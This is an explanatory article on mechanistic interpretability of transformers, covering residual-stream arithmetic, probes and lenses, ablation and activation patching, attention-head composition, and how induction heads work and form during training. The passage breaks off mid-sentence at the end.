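# How transformer layers compute: induction heads, factual recall and reasoning circuits, and their relation to changes in representation

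## What a transformer layer adds, and how its effect is tested

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. It computes these probabilities through a stack of layers, about a dozen in small models and a hundred or so in large ones. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes, until the predictions are good. People specify how the model learns but not the procedure it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on this problem. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover that procedure from the network's internal activity.

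### From a prompt to a prediction

A capable model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding table then gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports vectors of 768 numbers in the smallest version of the model and 12,288 in the largest.

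A transformer keeps one running vector at each token position, and each layer adds to it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream, and what it adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

The first of a layer's two parts is its attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. In the decoder-only models discussed here, a head cannot use later positions. The prediction after "in" depends on the vector at "in", so some head has to move information about the landmark from the position of "Colosseum"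 to the position of "in". Where a head attends depends on one set of weights, the QK circuit, and what it writes depends on another, the OV circuit. The heads in a layer work in parallel, and each adds its output independently.

The MLP layer comes second. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It does this separately at each position, using only the vector at that position. According to Barez and colleagues, attention usually moves information between positions, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts.

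After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

### The residual-stream update

Write hₗ for the vector at one position after layer l. With n heads in the layer, whose outputs are aₗ₁ to aₗₙ, and an MLP output mₗ, the update is

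hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (aₗ₁ + aₗ₂ + … + aₗₙ) + mₗ

The MLP layer takes its input after the attention heads have added their outputs. The equation leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling that each part of the layer applies to its input. For a fixed input, this rescaling is mostly multiplication by a constant, so analysts usually fold it into the neighbouring weights.

An invented model with two layers and three-dimensional vectors shows the arithmetic. Suppose the vocabulary has two candidates, and the unembedding takes the first coordinate as the score for "Rome" and the second as the score for "Paris". Neither score depends on the third coordinate. At the position of "in", the vector develops like this:

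| Step | Adds | Running vector | Rome | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 1, head A | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 1, head B | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Layer 1, MLP | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 3, 2) | 1 | 3 |
| Layer 2, all heads | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 2) | 2 | 3 |
| Layer 2, MLP | (3, −1, 0) | (5, 2, 2) | 5 | 2 |

The final scores give "Rome" a probability of about 95%. Because the components' contributions to the scores add, its winning margin of 3 can be divided exactly among them: −1 from the embedding, −1 from the first MLP layer, +1 from the heads of layer 2, +4 from the second MLP layer, and 0 from heads A and B.

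That accounting is correct but can mislead, because it leaves out indirect effects. Suppose head A fetched the landmark and stored "Italian" as +2 in the third coordinate, and the second MLP layer makes its large contribution only when that +2 is present. Then head A adds nothing directly to either score, but the answer still depends on it. A real model has very many such indirect routes. The largest GPT-3 has 96 layers of 96 heads, so the vector at a single position receives 9,216 head outputs and 96 MLP outputs.

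Some of the newest models depart from the single stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large models with downloadable weights, describes an arrangement called hyper-connections, in which several streams run side by side. If the rows of X are the streams, the update becomes

Xₗ₊₁ = BX + C·F(AX)

Here A combines the streams into one input for the layer F, C distributes the output back over the streams, and B mixes the streams together. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained versions with four streams and found that B matters little in the constrained form that DeepSeek uses. The average benchmark score was 55.4 without mixing and 55.0 with it. Without mixing, the state is again a plain sum of what the layers added. Still, *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and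 do not extend naturally to several.

### Tasks given by example

A prompt can also set a task. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) used prompts containing a question about the capital of France, the answer "Paris", and the same question about Poland. The model should continue with "Warsaw". Brown and colleagues call it in-context learning when a model performs a task from the text in its prompt, with no change to its weights. A few-shot prompt contains several worked examples (typically 10 to 100 in their experiments), a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction.

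Brown and colleagues used the term "learning" without taking a position on whether the model picks up a new task from the examples or recognises one it met in training. In both cases the weights stay the same, so the difference between a model naming capitals and the same model translating into French must lie in the activations, the vectors it computes while processing the prompt.

### Reading a vector: probes and lenses

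The oldest way to find out what a vector contains is to train a classifier on it. A researcher collects vectors from one layer over many prompts, labels each with a property of interest, such as the country of the landmark, and fits a linear function, called a linear probe, that predicts the label from the vector. If the probe does well on new prompts, the vectors contain the information in a form that a linear function can extract. A flexible enough classifier may succeed by memorising, so careful researchers also train the same probe on random labels and report the difference in accuracy.

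In the invented model, a probe on the vectors after layer 1 would find the third coordinate and score perfectly, even if the second MLP layer ignored that coordinate. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network receives three numbers i, j and k, and computes the intermediate values i + j, i + j + k, and k. Its output weights on these values are 0, 1 and 0, so its answer comes entirely from the second, but a probe on the first still recovers i + j without error. The same thing happens in trained language models. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes experiments in which researchers removed properties such as part of speech from a model's vectors, and found that high probe accuracy did not reliably predict a large loss of performance after the removal.

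The logit lens, introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to an intermediate vector, as if the remaining layers added nothing, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It needs no training or labels. Merullo and colleagues compare it to putting print statements in a program. When they applied it to GPT-2 Medium on a question about Poland, the top token was "Poland" at layer 18 and "Warsaw" after the MLP in layer 19 added its output.

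Such readings depend on the assumption that intermediate layers store a concept along the same direction as the final layer. In the invented model, the lens after layer 1 gives "Paris" 88% but does not show the Italian landmark, which is stored in the third coordinate. The lens does much worse in some real models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that on BLOOM and OPT 125M it often returned the input token in more than half of the layers, and that on GPT-Neo-2.7B it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. The lens also favoured some tokens over others regardless of the text. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was 4 or 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

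As a correction, the tuned lens fits a matrix A and an offset b for each layer to map the intermediate vector into the final layer's coordinates before the unembedding.

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(Ah + b)

Training adjusts A and b to bring the result as close as possible to the model's own final prediction. The readings became more accurate and far less biased. Belrose and colleagues also checked that the lens relies on features the model uses. They found the directions with the most influence on the lens and removed them from the model's vectors, which had disproportionately large effects on the output.

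Because the tuned lens learns to imitate the model's final answer, it can pick up on anything that correlates with that answer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports the criticism that, on prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer and miss the step. That is a serious fault for anyone studying how a model gets to an answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues proposed an alternative, the Jacobian lens. It replaces the trained correction with a measured one: how much a small change in the intermediate vector shifts the final vectors, averaged over a thousand prompts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) objects that this average need not behave like any of the individual cases in it.

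### Changing a vector: ablation and patching

To learn whether a model uses some information, a researcher has to interfere with that information and watch the output. The bluntest method is ablation. In the invented model, deleting the output of head A leaves the third coordinate at 0, so the second MLP layer adds nothing and the final scores are 2 for "Rome" and 3 for "Paris". The probability of "Rome" falls from 95% to 27%, which reveals a dependence on head A that was not visible in the sum of direct contributions.

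Deleting a component's output means setting it to zero, a value the later layers may never normally receive. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider it slightly more principled to substitute the component's average output over a dataset. A small effect is also hard to interpret, because models contain backup heads that become active when another head fails. One study they cite found that the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating an important head can have only a small effect.

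Ablation can target a direction as well as a component. If a probe has found a direction w for some property, subtracting from each vector its projection onto w removes what that probe could read. A drop in performance then suggests that the model needed it. But the subtraction may leave traces of the property behind or remove correlated properties too, and *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reviews evidence of both. If removing either of two properties has the same effect, the experiment cannot show which one the model relied on. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) discusses this limit as the Rashomon effect.

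Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while replacing one activation with its value from the first run. Suppose head A in the invented model writes −2 for a French landmark, and the second MLP layer then adds (−1, 3, 0). Patching only that head gives a final vector of (1, 6, −2), and the model outputs "Paris".

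The choice of the second prompt determines which components the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds the components that handle language, while swapping "the city of" for "the country of" finds those that choose the attribute. The experiment will miss components that treat both prompts alike, such as one that detects that a place name should follow.

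What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Putting a Louvre activation into the Colosseum run tests whether the original activation was necessary for "Rome", while putting a Colosseum activation into the Louvre run tests whether it is sufficient to bring "Rome" back. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a later component needs correct input from both of two heads. Corrupting one head breaks the answer, but restoring one in a corrupted run doesn't bring it back, because the other is still wrong. If either head is enough on its own, corrupting one changes nothing and restoring one recovers the answer. Running only one of the tests could therefore miss part of the mechanism. The way the prompt is corrupted and the measure of success can also alter the findings, as *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) showed on models of up to 6 billion parameters.

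Probes and lenses show that information is present, but it takes an intervention to show that the model uses it, at least on the prompts tested. A convincing account of a mechanism generally needs both kinds of evidence.

### Components and clouds

Researchers use these tools for two different purposes. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a forum post on the Jacobian lens, distinguishes techniques that find a model's variables from techniques that find its algorithm. Researchers studying the algorithm look for a circuit, a small set of heads and MLP layers with the connections between them, and try to state what each component contributes. In the invented model, for example, head A fetches the landmark and the second MLP layer converts it into a city.

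The other project starts from the vectors that thousands of prompts produce at one layer. It treats them as a cloud of points and tracks, from layer to layer, how many independent directions the cloud occupies, how similar it is to the cloud at another layer, and how cleanly a flat boundary separates the points by answer. Belrose and colleagues made one such measurement across the whole of Pythia 12B, without identifying individual heads. After excluding two outlying dimensions, they found that the pattern of variation in the vectors changed smoothly through the model and was less similar between layers that were further apart.

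In the invented model, the two descriptions are easy to match because one component causes each change in the cloud. Given many Italian and French landmarks, head A splits the cloud in two along the third coordinate, so the answers become separable in layer 1. The second MLP layer then moves the split into the coordinates that the unembedding reads.

In a real model, the update equation implies only that the movement of the points between two layers equals the sum of what the heads and the MLP layer add. That sum can have a hundred terms per layer, and properties such as the dimension of the cloud cannot be split among those terms as the score margin was. Researchers have identified a modest number of heads and MLP layers that carry out recognisable algorithms. Do these components also reshape the cloud, or do most of the measured changes come from other components?

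## How attention heads in different layers combine

An attention head can move information from one position to another. Many computations take more than one such move, with heads in later layers reading what heads in earlier layers wrote. The standard account of this process comes from Elhage and colleagues, who studied models with at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. They rewrote each model's output as a sum over the routes that information can take from the input tokens to the prediction.

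### One head, two matrices

Transformer code usually stacks the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies it by a large output matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head turns the product into a sum with one term per head, so researchers can study each head separately.

A head has four weight matrices. W_V turns the residual stream vector xⱼ at each position j into a short value vector. The head averages these value vectors using the attention weights Aᵢⱼ, where i is the current position, and W_O expands the average back to the size of the residual stream. In one line,

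output at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

The other two matrices determine the attention weights. W_Q turns the vector at the current position into a query, and W_K turns the vector at each available position into a key. The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of query and key, xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1.

A head's four weight matrices act only in two pairs. W_QK = W_QᵀW_K determines where the head attends, and W_OV = W_O W_V determines what it writes. In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions, so both products are 768 × 768 matrices, but each has rank at most 64 because each head works with 64 dimensions. W_OV can therefore read from at most 64 independent directions and write to at most 64, so two heads can easily use directions that don't overlap.

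### Models with no layers and with one

A transformer with no layers embeds the current token and immediately unembeds it. Its scores for the next token are W_U W_E t, where t is a vector with a 1 in the current token's entry and 0 elsewhere, W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The model has no access to earlier tokens, so the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, meaning how often one token follows another. The product W_U W_E also appears in every deeper transformer as the direct path from embedding to output. There it seems to cover bigrams that general grammar rules don't predict, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

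With one attention layer, the vector at position i becomes

xᵢ = W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ W_OVʰ W_E tⱼ

where h runs over the heads. Multiplying by the unembedding gives

logitsᵢ = W_U W_E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E) tⱼ

Elhage and colleagues call this step path expansion. It turns a product of layers into a sum in which each term is a path from an input token to the output. The attention scores expand in the same way, to tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QKʰ W_E) tⱼ.

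The brackets in these two formulas contain the head's OV and QK circuits, written as tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table gives the attention score between the current token and any earlier token. The OV table gives how much attending to an earlier token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. For a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Together, the tables describe skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current one jointly change the score of the next. One raises the score of "nes" after "Israel … K", because Israel's parliament is the Knesset.

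The one-layer models mostly learned to copy. In one of them, 10 of the 12 heads tended to raise the score of whatever token they attended to, judging by the eigenvalues of their OV tables.

Splitting a head into two tables also makes certain errors unavoidable. Suppose a head has learned the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". Both "in" and "at" give "keep" an attention weight of 0.5, and full attention to "keep" would add 4 to the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The head then correctly adds 2 to "mind" after "keep … in" and 2 to "bay" after "keep … at". But it also wrongly adds 2 to "bay" after "keep … in" and to "mind" after "keep … at", because the OV table does not depend on the current token. The effect always has the form f₁(earlier, current) × f₂(earlier, next), which cannot be large for the two real phrases and zero for the two false ones. Another head could correct these errors,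 or the direct path could lower "bay" after every "in". Elhage and colleagues often found errors of this kind in the tables, but did not measure how much they worsened the model's predictions.

The tables also can't be read one entry at a time, because the softmax divides a fixed total of attention among the earlier tokens. If "keep" has a score of 2 and the only other token has a score of 0, "keep" gets 88% of the attention. Adding a third token with a score of 5 cuts the share for "keep" to about 5%, so the skip-trigram has almost no effect, although neither table has changed. Because of this, even a one-layer model can compute some functions that no sum of skip-trigrams can, so skip-trigrams describe such a model only approximately.

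### Three kinds of composition

Heads in the same layer can combine by adding their outputs. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models to read sequences such as "John Mary John" and output the name that occurred only once. A model with one head gave each name a probability of about 50%, while a model with two heads in one layer was always right. In the two-head model, one head's output lay closest to the sum of the two names' vectors and the other's lay closest to the correct name's vector minus the wrong name's, so adding them largely cancelled the wrong name.

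With a second layer, an attention head can use the output of a head in the layer before it, which is called composition. The later head reads the residual stream through its query, key and value matrices, so composition can happen in three ways.

| Kind | Earlier output enters the later head's | What changes | Matrix M for the composition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | queries | what the current position attends to | W_QKᵀ |
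| K-composition | keys | which positions match a query | W_QK |
| V-composition | values | what information the head moves | W_OV |

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) examines an example of each kind of composition in GPT-2 small. Two occur when the model completes "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An early head marks "John" as a repeated name, and its output enters the values of an inhibition head (V-composition). The inhibition head's output then enters the queries of a mover head (Q-composition), so the mover head attends less to "John" and copies "Mary". The example of K-composition is the induction head, which relies on an earlier head that records at each position which token came before it.

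V-composition appears as an additional term when the path expansion is carried through two layers. With g for a head in the first layer and h for a head in the second, the logits are the direct path, plus one term for each head on its own, plus

Σ Aʰᵢₖ Aᵍₖⱼ (W_U W_OVʰ W_OVᵍ W_E) tⱼ

summed over all pairs of heads and all positions j and k. Each pair behaves like one additional head, with its own attention pattern (the product of the two patterns) and its own OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head. If both members attend to the previous token, for example, the virtual head attends two tokens back. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 144 real heads and 9,504 virtual heads of two members each.

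Q- and K-composition create no new terms in that sum, because they act inside the attention weights. Write the vector at each position as its embedding e plus the first layer's output o. The score in a second-layer head is then

(eᵢ + oᵢ)ᵀ W_QK (eⱼ + oⱼ) = eᵢᵀ W_QK eⱼ + oᵢᵀ W_QK eⱼ + eᵢᵀ W_QK oⱼ + oᵢᵀ W_QK oⱼ

The term with o only on the left is Q-composition, the term with o only on the right is K-composition, and the last term involves both. The softmax then acts on the scores for all positions together, so their effect on the output doesn't split into a separate part for each term. A pair of V-composed heads is equivalent to another head, because moving information twice is still moving information. Q- and K-composition change where a head attends, and that change has no such equivalent.

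Elhage and colleagues measured how much virtual heads contribute by recording a two-layer model's attention patterns and rerunning the model with those patterns held fixed, which preserved the effects of Q- and K-composition. They allowed only the direct path in one run, added the individual heads in the next, and then added the virtual heads. The virtual heads improved the predictions only slightly, although they suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

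The result was different in a two-layer model with one head per layer, trained on Adhikari's name task. Subtracting the first layer's output from the input to the second head's queries lowered accuracy by about 100%. Doing the same for the values lowered it by 93%, and for the keys by 27%. The model was tiny, the task had only 60 possible sequences, and the ablation was crude, but the contrast suggests that the mix of query, key and value composition depends on what the model has learned to do.

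### Finding composition in the weights

The residual stream is a sum, so a later layer's input matrix can be multiplied directly by an earlier layer's output matrix, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. Their composition score measures how large the product is for a pair of heads, relative to its factors:

score = ‖M W_OVᵍ‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W_OVᵍ‖)

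M is the later head's matrix from the table above, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 0 if the later head reads none of the directions the earlier head writes to, and it cannot exceed 1. Random matrices also overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the score expected for random matrices of the same shapes.

In the original figure for the two-layer model in "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", the only significant composition was K-composition between several induction heads and a single previous-token head. A later correction explained that the software had reordered the matrices to save time, which is valid when computing eigenvalues but changes a Frobenius norm. The resulting number reflected how much an induction head's queries draw on the same directions that the previous-token head moves, so it picked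 out induction and missed other composition. In the corrected figure, the link to the previous-token head remains, but two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

The score works less well in larger models. In GPT-2 small, Merullo and colleagues found that heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The signal became much clearer when they used the singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into 64 components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. One component of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above that head's average with the mover head. Deleting the highest-scoring component of an inhibition head generally weakened the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7–14%, although one of the four heads showed little effect. They found such narrow channels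 for Q- and V-composition but not for K-composition.

The composition score gives more weight to directions with large singular values, so a few strong directions can hide a broad overlap. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira's *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) proposes a measure that uses only the angles θ between the directions one head writes and those another reads. This measure, Σ cos²θ, ranges from 0 to 64 in GPT-2 small. In a two-layer model, it was high between the top induction head and each of two previous-token heads, while the composition score was high for only one of those pairs. Across all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small, the two measures have rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89. But among the pairs in the top 3% on either measure, which are the ones a researcher would investigate, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and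 0.19.

Ignoring strength can also mislead, because a shared direction may carry almost no signal. A score computed from weights alone can show that two heads are able to communicate, but not whether they do.

### MLP layers, normalisation and superposition

Path expansion cannot continue through MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The input to an MLP neuron expands into paths just as the logits did, and the neuron's output is added to the stream. But the neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input, and this function does not distribute over a sum. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns 3 + (−2) into 1, but applying it to each number separately and adding the results gives 3.

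Layer normalisation causes a milder problem. It divides each vector by its standard deviation. This rescales all paths through the same normalisation by the same factor, so it matters mainly when comparing paths that pass through different layers.

In *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) extend path expansion to both kinds of operation by replacing each nonlinear function with a truncated Taylor series. This splits a network with L blocks into 2ᴸ paths plus a remainder. With this method, they could extract tables of short word sequences from full language models without running any text through them. The remainder does not necessarily shrink as the series gets longer, so the paths may leave out an important part of the computation.

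Besides the algebraic difficulty, MLP layers are hard to analyze because most individual neurons respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues attributed this to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. The residual stream is also crowded, since halfway through a 50-layer model the preceding MLP layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

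One response is to replace the MLP layer with something easier to read. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained a much wider layer, called a transcoder, to imitate the MLP layer's output while keeping few of its units active at a time. Each unit, or feature, has an encoder vector that it reads with and a decoder vector that it writes. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is

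activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

The dot product is a virtual weight and is the same for every prompt, so only the activation changes. For a path through an attention head, the formula also includes the head's attention weight and W_OV. Researchers can learn what a feature responds to from the weights alone. For example, the tokens that most strongly activated one early feature in GPT-2 small were "owsky", "kowski", "chenko", "zyk" and "oglu", all endings of European surnames. In a blind rating of 50 features from a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 interpretable. Attribution graphs, which trace an answer back through such features, build on the same idea.

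In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that because a transcoder replaces the original layer with a different kind of function, it is hard to relate to the network's actual weights or to trust on unfamiliar text. They instead split the weight matrices of a four-layer model, in both attention and MLP layers, into simple components that add up to the original matrices. They trained the split so that any given input needs only a few components.

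The components did not correspond to individual attention heads. The model had a recognisable previous-token head, but it placed only about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and other heads in the layer also attended to that token. One query component and one key component, both spread across several heads, produced this attention to the previous token. Removing the query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. The heads seem to read largely different directions at the previous position, so together they may move more information than one head could, although Bushnaq and colleagues consider the evidence for this weak.

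## Induction heads: finding an earlier match and copying what followed

Names and set phrases recur in text, often with the same continuation. In FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages for training language models, about 60% of tokens already appear earlier in the same 4,000-token context (Godey and Artzi, *Copy-Paste Language Models*, 2026). An induction head uses this repetition by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and raising the score of the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues discovered these heads in their two-layer models.

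### The algorithm on "A B C A B"

If each letter is a token, the model should predict C after "A B C A B", because C followed "A B" the first time. To copy C, a head has to attend to the position just after the earlier B. If it attended to the earlier B, it would copy B instead. But nothing about C itself marks it as relevant.

A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies the missing information. At each position, it attends to the position before and writes that token's identity into the residual stream. The induction head then compares the current token with what the previous-token head wrote:

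| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Preceding token, as written | none | A | B | C | A |
| Match with the current token, B | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The query at position 5 represents B. The key at position 3 also represents B, because it comes from the shifted copy and not from C. If this match scores 5 and the other four positions score 0, the softmax gives position 3 a weight of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 4) = 148.4 / 152.4, or about 0.97.

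The OV circuit then copies the token at that position. If full attention to a token adds 6 to its score, C gains 5.8, and A and B each gain less than 0.1.

A longer context requires a stronger match. With 999 other positions at 0, a position with a score of 5 would receive only 13% of the attention, and it would need a score of about 10 to bring its share back to 96%. When there is no match, the induction heads in Elhage and colleagues' models attend to a special token at the start of the text. The value vector there is small, so the heads add almost nothing.

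In the notation for composition, with p for the previous-token head, the match score between the current position i and an earlier position j is

tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OVᵖ W_E) tⱼ₋₁

Induction needs large entries on the diagonal of the bracketed table, where each token is matched with itself. The rule is the same for every token, so it also works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. The copying heads in one-layer models are less flexible because they copy a token only where learned statistics make it plausible.

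*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-2 seems to have a second way of doing this. GPT-2 adds a vector encoding each token's position to the residual stream. At position 5 in the example, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous B and copies its position, 2. The induction head's query matrix shifts this to 3, so the head attends to C. This method changes the query instead of the key, and models that keep position information out of the residual stream can't use it.

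### Testing the algorithm in a two-layer model

The hardest test for an induction head is text whose only regularity is repetition. Elhage and colleagues drew a sequence of tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated it three times. Knowledge of English doesn't help predict such a sequence, but the heads still attended to the earlier copy of the token that would come next.

Elhage and colleagues also checked the weights. For the algorithm to work, the bracketed table above must match tokens with themselves, and the head's OV table must raise the score of whichever token the head attends to. Both properties should produce positive eigenvalues. An eigenvector of the OV table with a positive eigenvalue is a mixture of tokens that raises its own scores when the head attends to it. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. When they plotted every head by how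 positive the eigenvalues of its two tables were, all the induction heads fell in the corner where both sets were strongly positive.

This check adds evidence even though the heads were first picked out by the strength of their connection to the previous-token head, because a strong connection could just as well have had negative eigenvalues. A more serious limitation is that positive eigenvalues show copying only on average. For example, the table with rows (−1, −4) and (2, 5) has eigenvalues 1 and 3, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own score by 1.

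### Recognising induction heads by their behaviour

In models with MLP layers, reading the algorithm from the weights is much harder. Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behavior on a repeated random sequence. An induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the attended token's score (copying).

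The prefix-matching score measures the first property. For a sequence of N random tokens followed by a second copy, *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the formula

score = (1 / (N − 1)) Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed from i = N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. In "A B C A B C", N is 3, so the formula averages the weight from the second A to the first B and the weight from the second B to the first C. A head that always attends to the right place scores 1.

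Large models have many such heads. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) found that about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more, with some as high as 0.98. Small models have strong ones too. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) reports that the best head in each of eight open models scored between 0.87 and 0.98, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. The score measures only where a head attends, not how much the model's predictions depend on it.

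### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, or circuits like them, carry out most in-context learning in large models. They measured this learning mainly by how much better the model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the start, which is a broader measure than performance on few-shot tasks. Their score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, so a more negative score means the model gains more from the additional context.

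They followed 34 models through training. In every model with more than one layer, the gain rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which was 1–2% of the training run for the large models. A gain of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. The gain then stayed almost constant and was similar in small and large models.

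Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss curve, otherwise smooth, also showed a small bump. One-layer models, which cannot compose heads, showed none of these changes.

The transition changed the predictions that induction should affect. Olsson and colleagues compared models before and after it on the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book. The later models were much better at completing "Dursleys", a repeated name that the tokenizer splits into several pieces. But they were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". A general improvement in language ability would not explain that mistake.

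The coincidence in timing may still have a common cause. The models may have been learning to compose layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits at the same time. The timing is also less precise for the large models, which had only about 15 training snapshots. The mechanism may also change after the transition, even though the score stays constant. Predictions at token 50 keep improving, so maintaining the same gain from a better starting point may require new mechanisms.

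### Shifting the transition

Ablating a head in a finished model shows that the model needs it at that point, but not that the head's formation produced the ability, as Barez and colleagues point out. Testing the second claim requires an intervention during training. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single head could perform induction. Each head's key at position j became a mixture of two keys,

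kⱼ ← s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

where the model learns a separate value of s, between 0 and 1, for each head. With s = 0, the key for C in "A B C A B" is simply the key for B, and the head no longer needs help from a previous-token head.

One-layer models with this change developed the in-context gain, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. This is good evidence that induction is enough to produce a large gain, but weaker evidence about large models, which may also have several other mechanisms.

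Researchers can also intervene on the training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), Chen, Luo and Pan estimated how much each training sample contributed to forming particular heads in four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then retrained the models on altered data. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, made the induction heads form later, and repeating those samples made them form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect. The in-context gain rose and fell along with the heads.

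The influential samples were full of repetition: XML, LaTeX, database entries and even meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". They were spread evenly through the training data, so a sudden increase in their number did not cause the abrupt change. They were also not essential, since induction scores still rose when the researchers masked 95% of the samples in the window, and the altered models eventually reached similar scores.

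These experiments strengthen the causal case, but they don't completely isolate the effect of induction heads. Repetitive text could encourage both induction heads and other circuits that use earlier context, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

Godey and Artzi made copying easier in another way. They added an output component that assigns probabilities to earlier positions and passes them directly to the tokens at those positions. Models with up to 1.7 billion parameters relied on fewer induction heads in their ordinary layers when they had this component, which suggests that it did some of the copying those heads would otherwise do.

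### Removing the heads

The clearest evidence for small models comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues ablated attention heads in attention-only models with up to six layers and found that almost all of the in-context gain came from induction heads. Only the attention heads and the direct path contribute to these models' predictions, so the effects of ablation are fairly easy to interpret.

With MLP layers, the gain may also depend on interactions between the attention heads and the MLPs. Ablating a head disrupts these interactions too, and the size of the effect no longer shows how much the head does on its own. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations at all for their full-scale models. They rated their evidence as follows:

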